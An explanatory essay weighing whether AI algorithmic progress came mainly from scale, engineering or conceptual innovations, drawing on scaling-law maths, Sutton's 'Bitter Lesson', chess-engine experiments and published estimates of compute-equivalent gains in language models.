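# Whether AI algorithmic progress came mainly from scale and engineering or from new ideas

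## What counts as scale, engineering and ideas, and how progress is measured

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in methods that lets developers build a system of a given ability with less computation. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, most of this computation goes into training, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. Developers tend to use the computation that better methods save, and a good deal more, on larger training runs.

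Researchers disagree about what kind of work produced the savings, and the answer matters in practice now that AI systems write code well. Engineering here means running a bigger experiment, finding what broke, fixing it and running it again. If most of the gain came from such work, an AI system that codes competently but produces no original ideas could advance much of AI research. If the gain depended on a few rare ideas, the same system would speed up the work around them, but the field would still have to wait for the next one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, leans towards engineering. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) judges that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas and may not need to, although he expects slower progress without them.

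### Three candidates

People often debate whether AI algorithmic progress came from engineering or from new ideas. Scale is a third possible source, and it causes a lot of the confusion.

Scale means more of the same inputs: more compute, more data, larger models. A developer who takes a recipe that worked last year and trains it with ten times the compute has scaled it. (Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives the best-known argument that general methods which exploit computation win in the end.)

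Engineering is the work of making known methods run stably and efficiently. For example, an engineer might rewrite a kernel, the low-level code that maps an operation such as matrix multiplication onto a chip, so that the chip finishes the same calculation faster. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research along similar lines. Research engineers write the code for experiments, make sure runs don't crash, fix bugs and find efficiency gains, while research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve compute. The two roles overlap in practice. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, from the research institute Epoch AI, researchers described forming hypotheses as vital but brief, and coding and debugging as similarly important but slower, so hours worked are a poor guide to what produced the progress.

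A conceptual innovation is a new method or understanding that changes what people build. The usual example is the transformer, which replaced recurrent neural networks as the standard design for language models.

Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, often LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each token, it updates a memory state, which is a list of numbers summarizing the text so far, and learned gates control how much of the old state it keeps. Information from the first word of a page reaches the last word only by passing through every step in between. These steps must happen in order, so they cannot be divided among extra processors to get through a single text faster.

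The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the LSTM's running memory with a mechanism called attention, a change of design that debugging an LSTM would not produce. Attention relates each position in the text directly to the others (only to the earlier ones, in a model that generates text) and computes how much each should contribute to the reading of the rest. An LSTM processes a text of 1,000 tokens in 1,000 successive steps. A transformer layer makes up to a million pairwise comparisons, but it can make them in parallel during training because the whole text is already available. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) describes the tradeoff: the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, while the number of sequential steps stays fixed.

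Scale, engineering and ideas are separate possible sources of progress, so progress from scale is not necessarily progress from engineering. A company can scale by raising money, buying chips and running an old training method on them, and an AI that codes well contributes nothing to the purchase. Large runs do need engineers to spread one model over thousands of chips and keep it training, so every claim about scale includes some engineering. But evidence for scale supports the engineering view only if skilled labour, more than chips or money, limited how fast training runs could grow.

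Some innovations can be credited to ideas, engineering or scale, depending on who classifies them. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the "experts", so only part of the network runs on each input. The model can then have far more parameters without a matching rise in computation per token. Clark names mixture-of-experts, along with the transformer, as a rare paradigm-shifting idea. Sanderson and colleagues trace its foundations to 1991, but they attribute its success in modern models largely to later work, above all techniques for running many experts in parallel across distributed hardware. They also think it helps most in very large models. On their account, engineering made an old idea useful, at a scale that was out of reach when the idea was new.

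Work on data is also hard to classify as engineering or ideas. Filtering bad text out of a training set can be tedious work or require insight, and it saves compute either way. A newsletter post from Epoch AI therefore uses the term "software progress" in preference to "algorithmic progress", which it describes as probably a misnomer. Software progress covers all gains in training efficiency from better algorithms and better data.

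### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation for transformers is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues use it in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the model's prediction and four to compute the correction. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP. As Pearce and Song note in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), the same amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more.

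Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gives a probability of one in ten to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. At one in five, the loss is about 1.6. Researchers average this over text that the model has not seen. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because the earlier words in a text don't fully determine the next one.

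A scaling law ties the two quantities together. In the simplest form,

L = E + A·C^(−a)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, E the floor that no amount of compute removes, A a constant that sets the height of the curve, and a the scaling exponent, which says how fast loss falls as compute grows. If one subtracts E and plots what remains on logarithmic axes, the curve becomes a straight line with slope −a. Kaplan and colleagues studied such curves for transformer language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), varying model size, data and compute.

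The exponents are small, so reducing loss through scale takes large increases in compute. If a = 0.1, a round number for illustration, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about a thousand times the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes such a law as a local empirical model. It fits the range in which it was measured, and other experimental regimes can have other slopes. Extending the line by several factors of ten therefore assumes that the same law still holds there.

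### Compute-equivalent gain

Innovations improve different things, measured in different units, so comparing them requires a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed training compute and called the resulting figure the compute-equivalent gain. It is the estimated factor by which training compute would have to increase for the old method to perform as well as the new one. For example, if a model trained with the new method on 10^24 FLOP performs as well as the old method would with 3×10^24 FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain is 3.

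An algorithmic gain is always relative to an older method, called the reference algorithm. Effective compute is the gain multiplied by the compute used. With a threefold gain, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3×10^24 FLOP, measured in FLOP of the old method. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu used effective compute to express a rate of progress. If new methods halve the compute needed for a fixed performance every year, the effective compute of a given amount of actual compute doubles every year.

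The figure applies to only one test, and Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on a benchmark may not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. It is also accurate only if both methods ran at their best. If a team tunes the new method for weeks and the old one for an afternoon, part of the apparent gain from the idea comes from tuning.

The measure is also biased against engineering. A faster kernel saves time and money without reducing the number of FLOPs, so its compute-equivalent gain is exactly 1. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, make this point about FlashAttention, which computes attention faster without changing the FLOP count, and about methods that mainly keep training stable. Such work is either left out or counted as scale, since cheaper operations allow larger training runs.

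### Gains that hold at every size and gains that grow

So far the gain of 3 has been a single number measured at one training size. Gundlach and colleagues replace it with a function f(C), the factor by which a new method can reduce the old method's compute C and still match its result. An innovation is scale-invariant if f is constant and scale-dependent if f changes with C. Sanderson and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, using the terms "compute-independent" and "compute-dependent". They add that the label describes the scale at which the benefit appears. Researchers may well have found a compute-dependent innovation in a small experiment.

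The scaling law shows where the difference comes from. Give both methods the same floor E, let the old one have constant A and exponent a, and let the new one have constant B and exponent b. Setting their losses equal gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant, so the new line runs parallel to the old one on the logarithmic plot. If b is larger than a, the new line is steeper and the gain grows with C. The table applies this to the earlier example. Its scale-dependent case uses invented exponents of 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one.

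| Old-method run (FLOP) | New method, scale-invariant gain | New method, scale-dependent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10^21 | 10^21 (gain 3) | 4×10^21 (gain 0.75) |
| 3×10^24 | 10^24 (gain 3) | 10^24 (gain 3) |
| 3×10^27 | 10^27 (gain 3) | 2.5×10^26 (gain 12) |

A researcher who tried the scale-dependent method at the smallest size would find it worse than the old one and might discard it, even though it saves more than 90% of the compute at the largest size.

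Scale can also explain a saving in compute. A method is scale-dependent if its advantage over the old method varies with training size, whatever the shape of the curve. A steeper exponent is only one way this can happen. If the advantage grows with size, a developer who only trains larger models each year will record a larger gain over the old method each year, without inventing anything further. Ho and colleagues' main model treats progress as steady growth in an effective budget, but they acknowledge that progress could also come through changed exponents.

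### What each reading predicts

On the engineering reading, the field advances mostly through a loop that Clark describes, in which researchers take a system that performs well, scale up some aspect of it, see what breaks, fix it, and scale again. He writes that very little of this requires "extremely out-of-leftfield insights", though the transformer and mixture-of-experts count as exceptions. If this is right, a decomposition of past progress, which assigns each change its share of the total gain, should show many modest improvements to known methods, none accounting for much of the total. It is harder to say whether the gains should hold at every size, because a fix for something that breaks only in very large runs would look scale-dependent.

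If progress came mainly from new ideas, one or two innovations would account for most of the gain, and a model that combined the old design with every later refinement would still lag far behind. There would also be long quiet stretches between jumps. Gains multiply where they do not interfere with each other, so analysts often calculate shares from the logarithm of the total gain. If the total gain is a factor of 1,000, an innovation that contributes a factor of 100 has a share of two thirds, and refinements that together contribute a factor of 10 have the remaining third.

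Scale-dependent gains are hard to classify as progress from ideas or from scale. Suppose a design accounts for most of the measured progress at 10^24 FLOP but very little at 10^18. The gain could be credited to the design, or to scale, since the design was worth little without the extra compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, raises the possibility that bigger experiments also make such designs easier to discover, because a large advantage over a well-tuned older method is easier to notice than a small one. Good ideas would then be less rare than they look, and the scarce input would be the compute needed to find them.

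## The argument from the history of AI

People who credit progress mainly to scale or engineering usually begin with the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error, with rewards for success), drew a lesson about scale from 70 years of AI research. Clark and his company, Anthropic, have since made a stronger claim about engineering.

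### What Sutton argued

Sutton starts by observing that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers typically treat the computing power they have as fixed during a project, and under that assumption they can often improve a program fastest by building in what experts know about the problem. But far more computation becomes available soon after the project ends, and the built-in knowledge may then limit the program by making it more complicated and less able to use the new machines. Sutton grants that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks that in practice working on one takes time away from the other, and that researchers grow attached to the approach they chose.

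He describes a four-step pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system. The system improves at once, and they find the work satisfying. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge may hold back further progress. Then a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search (trying many options and comparing where they lead) and learning (adjusting a program from data or experience).

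His first example is chess. Many chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied instead on massive, deep search, and these researchers complained that brute force was not a general strategy. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, although learning mattered there as well as search. Programs played against themselves and learned to estimate which positions lead to a win.

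In speech recognition, the contest came much earlier, in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a sequence of unseen states, with probabilities of moving between them. The statistical methods won, and over the following decades statistics came to dominate language processing. Deep learning, which uses even less built-in knowledge and even more computation, later took over speech recognition. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges, for simple solids known as generalized cylinders, or for SIFT features, a hand-designed way of describing small patches of an image. They have since replaced these methods with deep networks that have only convolution, which applies the same small filter at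 every position in an image, and certain kinds of invariance built in.

Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and that people should build in only methods that can discover structure for themselves. This is narrower than the claim that only scale matters, because he rejects hand-built knowledge of a particular domain but not new general methods. His examples include many methods that were once new, such as hidden Markov models and learning from self-play. In describing the breakthroughs, he writes that massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", but he says almost nothing about how hard it was to find those means. Someone could accept the whole essay and still believe that the field spends long periods waiting for its next general method.

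### The claim about perspiration

Clark thinks AI research is closer to building with Lego than to discovering general relativity. He points to the cycle of scaling a system and fixing what breaks, and to the many experiments that repeat an earlier one with different settings. Intuition helps researchers choose which settings to vary, but a program can make that choice too. An early example is neural architecture search, in which a program tries different network designs. Clark also quotes Thomas Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, which still feels right to him.

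Anthropic made nearly the same argument in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, a month after Clark. It was answering the objection that people still choose which problems to work on, and that this choice may matter most. Anthropic replies that "eureka" moments are rare and that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, with Clark's loop of scaling and fixing in between. It concludes that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a team can run and how soon it gets results. Anthropic expects AI to keep speeding up research even if its model Claude never learns to choose good problems, because each person could direct far more work than before.

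Anthropic and Clark both concede two exceptions, the transformer and mixture-of-experts. Clark, who expects slower progress without new ideas, also leaves open how much of research, as distinct from engineering, AI systems can take over. He is also unsure how creative they are. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. No more impressive insight has replaced that example in ten years, which Clark considers weak evidence against machine creativity.

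Anthropic concedes more by describing a scenario in which progress stalls because scaling compute and data cannot produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Further progress would then require a new idea, such as an architecture to replace the transformer. Anthropic considers this scenario unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve.

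The two texts are not independent evidence, since Clark co-founded Anthropic and they share their examples and the line from Edison. They are useful as descriptions of how research looks to people inside a leading company, but neither counts innovations or estimates how much each contributed. "Years apart" describes how often big ideas arrive, and a rare idea can still account for most of the gain. Suppose that steady fixes cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 every year, and that one new architecture in five years cuts it by a factor of 30. Over the five years, the fixes multiply to about 7.6. If one divides the credit in proportion to the logarithms of the two factors, the architecture gets a little over 60% of it, even though researchers may have spent nearly all of that time on fixes. Measuring how much the transformer actually contributed requires experiments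 that replace it with an older design.

### Chess as a test

Chess has the best records of Sutton's four cases. Many old programs still run, so people can test old software on new computers and new software at the speed of old computers. Elo ratings also make players from different decades roughly comparable. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points.

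A faster computer lets the same chess program look further ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) illustrates the computation required with a game in which each side always has ten possible moves. Looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. Better software can skip hopeless lines or judge the resulting positions more accurately. Most chess programs do this computation during the game, whereas the figures for language models mostly concern training, so the two are only loosely comparable.

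Thompson and colleagues collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019, while the computing power used grew by a factor of 10^8. They fitted a line to 31 observations and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. Variation in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. They attribute the remaining 12% to factors such as algorithmic improvement independent of computing power.

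The 88% figure is weaker evidence for scale than it looks, because computing power is the regression's only explanatory variable. Over the same six decades, later chess programs tended to have both better code and faster machines, so the 88% includes some of the gain from better software. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by citing experiments in each field which show that more computing power improves results. But these experiments don't separate the contribution of computing power from that of the software that improved alongside it.

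For Go, the same method gives almost the same slope, 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, but computing power explains only 49% of the variation. One possible reason is that Go programs improved sharply in 2006 because of a new idea, Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating many games that follow from it. The ratings are also rougher, since Thompson and colleagues had to infer them from opponents' ranks and handicaps.

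In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace tried to separate the effect of hardware from that of algorithms. She found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and that hardware could account for roughly half of that gain. She calls the estimates very noisy. For example, one older calculation attributes so much of the improvement between 1978 and 1989 to hardware that software would have contributed roughly nothing, which she finds implausible. In 2008 a Swedish rating list moved to faster computers at the same time as a new version of the program Rybka took the lead, so the jump in its ratings reflects both changes. Across her six areas, which included factoring and physics simulation, gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and they tended to come in small steps. This gives some support to the view that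 progress came from many modest improvements, although her data end in 2013, before most of the deep learning era.

A controlled test can do better than subtraction. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered prizes for a test that would distinguish better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. In his first match, the new program plays on old hardware, and the tester finds how little computation it needs to beat the old program there. In the second, the old program plays on new hardware, and the tester finds how much extra computation it needs to keep up. The match on old hardware measures improvement at the job developers built the old program to do. The match on new hardware also picks up adaptation to large machines, so it tests for scale-dependent gains.

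A contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as Hippke ran versions of both. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) slowed Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, to the speed it would have on a 1997 home computer. It still played at about Kasparov's level. Contemporary programs on home computers did not reach that level until about 2006, so the better software would have brought it to them about ten years sooner. Hippke had previously estimated that a 1994 machine would be enough, a date that Thompson and colleagues repeat, but revised the estimate after using measurements of Stockfish's speed on old processors.

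In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over that period, good consumer processors became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the computation to match Stockfish 13. With the 8-fold increase that hardware progress had provided, it closed 30% of the rating gap measured by Stockfish's tests against itself, or 50% of the gap on a list that compares many programs.

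He then played Rebel 6, a strong program from the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13 on equal modern hardware. In 1,911 games, Rebel drew 18 and won none. Moving Rebel from a 1994 computer to a modern one, about 200 times faster, had raised its rating by about 274 points. The total gap between Rebel on the 1994 computer and Stockfish on the modern one was 1,215 points, so hardware accounted for 23% and software for 77%. Given Hippke's margin of error, hardware's share could be anywhere from about 17% to 28%. The slope that Thompson and colleagues fitted predicts a gain of about 557 points from a 200-fold speedup, twice what Rebel gained. One would expect roughly this difference if their slope includes the effect of software that improved as computers did.

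Software's share is larger over the longer period because a fixed program gains less and less from extra computation. When Hippke halved Stockfish 8's computation from about 17 million positions per move, the program lost 14 points. When he halved it from about 8,500, the program lost 335. An old program on a much faster machine has reached the point where more computation adds little, so most of the remaining gap counts as software. Hippke concludes that a fixed percentage is not a good answer.

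Cheap computing also helped to produce the better software, so the 77% is not a measure of ideas, or even of human work. Since version 12, Stockfish has used a neural network to judge positions, and the match result leaves out the computation used to train it. Christiano wanted to exclude learned components and tables of openings and endgames where they took more computation than was available to the old program's developers, because including them could make human research look more productive than it was. Hippke notes that Stockfish's developers test changes by playing many fast games, which also takes computation.

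A commenter on Christiano's post described most of the history of chess programs as an accumulation of small tricks, such as faster ways to store a position, better evaluation functions, and opening and endgame tables. If that is right, the software gains resemble the modest fixes that Clark has in mind. They fit Sutton's lesson less well, because several of these tricks are hand-built knowledge about chess, and they kept improving programs that already relied on search.

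### Objections and replies

Chess programmers could add small tricks for decades because they already had tree search. The methods that won in Sutton's cases are themselves ideas. Someone had to think of learning a position's value from self-play before anyone could scale it up. Sutton can reply that such ideas worked well only once computation was cheap, and that a general method can keep producing gains for decades without another invention. Both points are reasonable, but the method is still necessary, so the remaining question is how often a field needs a new one.

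The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a broader objection in *A Better Lesson* (2019), published within days of Sutton's essay. He points out that people designed the front end of convolutional networks to recognize an object anywhere in the picture. Making a network learn this from examples would, he thinks, take many orders of magnitude more computation. He adds that such networks lack other knowledge they need. People allow for changes in lighting when they judge colour, and they know that stop signs are red, but a network trained for autonomous driving read a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. If developers try to fix this with huge labelled datasets, he argues, people are still supplying knowledge through the labels. For Brooks, the human ingenuity has moved elsewhere, and it is "sleight of hand" to say that it has gone.

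Sutton's essay mentions convolution among the few things that modern vision systems keep, so part of the disagreement is about how much structure counts as building in knowledge. A reader who commented on Brooks's essay sensibly proposed a middle position, which is to encode constraints that rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, and learn the rest. Brooks's examples are evidence against the view that computation alone was enough. They are weaker evidence against Clark, because the human work Brooks lists includes convolution, which was a conceptual innovation, but also preparing labelled data and fitting chips to particular networks, which look more like engineering.

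Brooks also doubted that computation would stay cheap. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. Sutton's argument depends on falling prices, but developers can also scale by spending more. Thompson and colleagues studied five areas, including weather forecasting, oil exploration and the two games, and found that system designers had paid to increase computing power faster than hardware improved. Because steady gains in performance required exponential increases in computing power, Thompson and colleagues expect this to become harder to afford when hardware progress slows.

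The way people choose their cases is also a problem. Grace warns that the algorithmic problems people talk about may be those with unusually fast progress, and she trusts competitions more than retrospective surveys. Sutton picked his four cases after general methods had won in them, so general methods that used a great deal of computation and failed are less likely to appear. The speech example is less open to this objection, because DARPA's competition compared the two approaches before anyone knew the result. Chess has a different selection problem, which the same commenter on Christiano's post pointed out. People choose it for its long and consistent record, which favours problems where progress was slow over those solved by a single breakthrough.

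Selection can also distort the record in the other direction, in favor of new ideas, because a new architecture gets a name and a paper while thousands of small repairs mostly get neither. Robert Houdart, who wrote the leading chess program Houdini, credited much of its strength to techniques from the open-source programs IPPOLIT and Stockfish. A history that listed only the champion programs would leave out that contribution.

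### Whether language models fit the lesson

Sutton disputes that large language models exemplify his lesson, although they look like its best example yet because they apply a general learning method to ever more computation. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), reports that Sutton considers them a dead end. In Patel's reconstruction of the argument, these models cannot learn on the job, so developers will need a new architecture for continual learning no matter how far they scale. Patel's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) adds the criticisms that the models use compute inefficiently and depend on human data that will not scale. Patel accepts some of these criticisms, but he thinks that learning by imitation complements reinforcement learning.

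The disagreement is partly about what counts as built-in knowledge. Nobody writes rules of grammar into a language model by hand, but the model learns from text in which people have recorded what they know. If that makes it another system that depends on human knowledge, Sutton's lesson implies that it will level off. Someone who agrees with Sutton here would expect the next large advance to need a conceptual innovation, even though people often cite his essay in favour of scale. Anthropic's scenario of a stall also ends with the need for a conceptual innovation.

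The history supports the view that general methods that can use more computation have repeatedly overtaken systems built on expert knowledge. To measure how much of the progress came from computation and how much from new methods, researchers have to run the old method with the new computation and the new method with the old. Hippke could do this for chess, but hardware's share still ranged from 23% to 50%, depending on the period and the rating list. For speech and vision, Sutton gives only the order of events.

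## Estimates from the record of published models

Most estimates of algorithmic progress in AI come from models that developers have already trained and described, because retraining old language models with modern amounts of compute would be expensive. Researchers collect each model's date, training compute and some measure of its performance, then estimate how much less compute later models need to perform equally well. They call this trend algorithmic progress.

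Some studies fix a level of ability and track the least compute any model has used to reach it. Others use all the models to fit an equation that relates performance to model size, data and date.

### The least compute for a fixed ability

Hernandez and Brown (2020) produced the best-known early result, for image classification. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. This amounts to a halving about every 16 months, which is faster than the two-year doubling that Moore's law describes for hardware.

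How much algorithms seem to matter depends on the level of performance chosen for the comparison. Early designs can reach an easy level with a modest increase in compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. An early design might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard level, and algorithms then seem to explain almost all of the improvement.

Ho and colleagues looked for later language models that predicted text about as well as three well-known ones and tracked how much compute each had needed. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, while for GPT-2 it halved every 5.9 months and for Gopher every 6.9 months. Few models of known compute fall close to any one level of performance, so the researchers used these figures only as a check and relied on a fitted equation.

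### One equation for 231 models

For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. They had enough information to use 231 of them. They began with a form of the scaling law that separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

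They then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the publication date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N·e^(g_N·(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(g_D·(Y − Y₀))

In this equation, a token in 2020 counts for more than a token in 2015, and g_D is the rate at which a token's value grows each year. The date stands in for everything researchers changed, including the transformer and cleaner data, because the equation has no separate terms for these changes.

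The growth rate of effective data, g_D, is the rate at which loss falls per year with the amount of data held fixed, divided by the rate at which loss falls as the data grow. The central estimates of these rates are 0.036 and 0.040, so g_D is about 0.9 and effective data doubles roughly every nine months. For model size, the corresponding estimates are 0.004 and 0.068, so effective model size doubles only about every 12 years. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add, and effective compute doubles in a little under nine months.

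Ho and colleagues' own median, from refitting the equation to many resampled versions of the data, is 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which most later writers round to three. They also tested how well around 90 versions of the equation predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions had a combined median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The split between model size and data is much less certain than the total. Neither time effect is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself, because when one estimate goes up the other goes down.

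Ho and colleagues extrapolated from 2014, the year of the earliest model with known compute, to 2023 and calculated that better algorithms were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. This figure is extremely sensitive to the rate of progress. If the required compute halves every 8.4 months for exactly nine years, the gain is about 7,400-fold. The ends of the confidence interval for the halving time give gains of about 190-fold and about 17 million-fold.

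Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. They never observed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold gain, between any two models in their data, and they warn that some innovations help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues later challenged the figure with experiments that suggest a gain of perhaps 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP.

### How the credit divides

Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, which on a logarithmic scale accounts for a little under two thirds of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that involves adding the changes between an old model and a new one in every possible order and averaging the improvement from each change. By this method, larger models and more data account for 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance, and algorithms for 5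 to 40%.

The share of improvement due to algorithms depends heavily on the two models compared. Algorithms account for 41% of the improvement from a recurrent network of 2012 to an LSTM of 2016, but 19% of the improvement from that network to GPT-3. They account for only 5% of the improvement from an early text-generating transformer of 2018 to GPT-2 in 2019. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2018, so they think the share more likely fell because spending on compute sped up than because ideas ran out.

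To estimate the transformer's contribution, they added a factor to the equation that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same proportion. Their data included 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. The transformers' reducible loss was about 4.6% lower. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, this small difference is equivalent to using 7.2 times the compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. At the average rate of progress, a 7.2-fold gain takes about two years, so Epoch AI credits the transformer with almost two years of progress in its summary of the paper.

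Gundlach and colleagues cite the same paper for a gain of about 60 from the transformer. The number probably comes from a passage in which Ho and colleagues describe an older result by Hernandez and Brown, that a 2017 transformer matched the English-to-French translation of Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, with 61 times less compute. That comparison covers one task and two systems three years apart, so it includes whatever else changed between them. The figure of 7.2 is an average over many models after the equation adjusts for the date. Progress that came with the transformer can therefore be counted in the time trend, which would make the transformer's share too small.

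Ho and colleagues give another reason to think 7.2 may be too low. If the transformer made it practical to use far more compute, some of the gain they credit to scale also depended on the transformer. They also did not control for the length of text each model could take into account, and transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts.

The other innovation they single out is the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which changed how developers divide compute between model size and data. They estimated its effect by comparing it with the older scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues, without using the 231 models. They calculated a gain of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, rising to 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM. Epoch AI's summary equates the change with 8 to 16 months of progress.

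If the transformer's gain is 7.2 and Chinchilla's is 4, their combined gain is about 29, or about a third of the total gain of 22,000 on a logarithmic scale. Using the top of the transformer's interval raises the share to about half. On this evidence, at least half of the measured progress came from something other than the two best-known innovations, which fits a history of many modest improvements better than one of a few large ones. But the equation does not show what those improvements were, and the argument depends on the accuracy of the 7.2 and 22,000 figures.

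### Later estimates

Ho and colleagues measured loss on old collections of text, and their data ended in 2023. Later studies measure ability on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, but such tests quickly become too easy to separate the best models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, which is possible if enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

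They then assumed that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

ability = k·log(compute) + b

Here k is the return to compute, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Compute and methods improved together across the whole record, which makes their effects hard to separate. So k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within a family, such as Meta's Llama 2, whose members share the same training methods and data. That estimate was then used to calculate b for every model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

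This figure depends on three Llama families with four models each. The original Llama gives a yearly gain of a factor of 5 and Llama 2 a factor of 4, but Llama 3.1, in which extra compute improved ability less, gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues found the Llama 3.1 result suspicious but had no strong reason to drop it. When they followed the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9. Both calculations assume the same gain at every training size, which they did not have enough data to test.

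Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead measured ability by time horizon. This metric, developed by the AI evaluation organization METR, is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They modeled the growth rate of the time horizon as a constant times the sum of the growth rates of compute and algorithms. They estimated the constant within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which gave algorithmic progress of about 3.5× per year. The linear relationship held reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although it flattened somewhat at the high end.

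The highest estimate uses the simpler design again. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied models released between 2023 and 2025. He took their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks and, for each of 13 score levels, tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it. Among levels with enough models to fit a line, the compute required fell by a median factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, giving more weight to the levels he trusted, was a factor of 57 a year.

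The individual levels show how fragile this estimate is. The compute required to reach a score of 50 fell by a factor of 2 a year, while the compute required to reach 45 fell by a factor of 30,000. The line for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which by Scher's figures reached the same level with far less. As he points out, nobody made a tenfold algorithmic improvement in that week. Removing Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1-405B, lowered the weighted average to 44 and left the median at 16.

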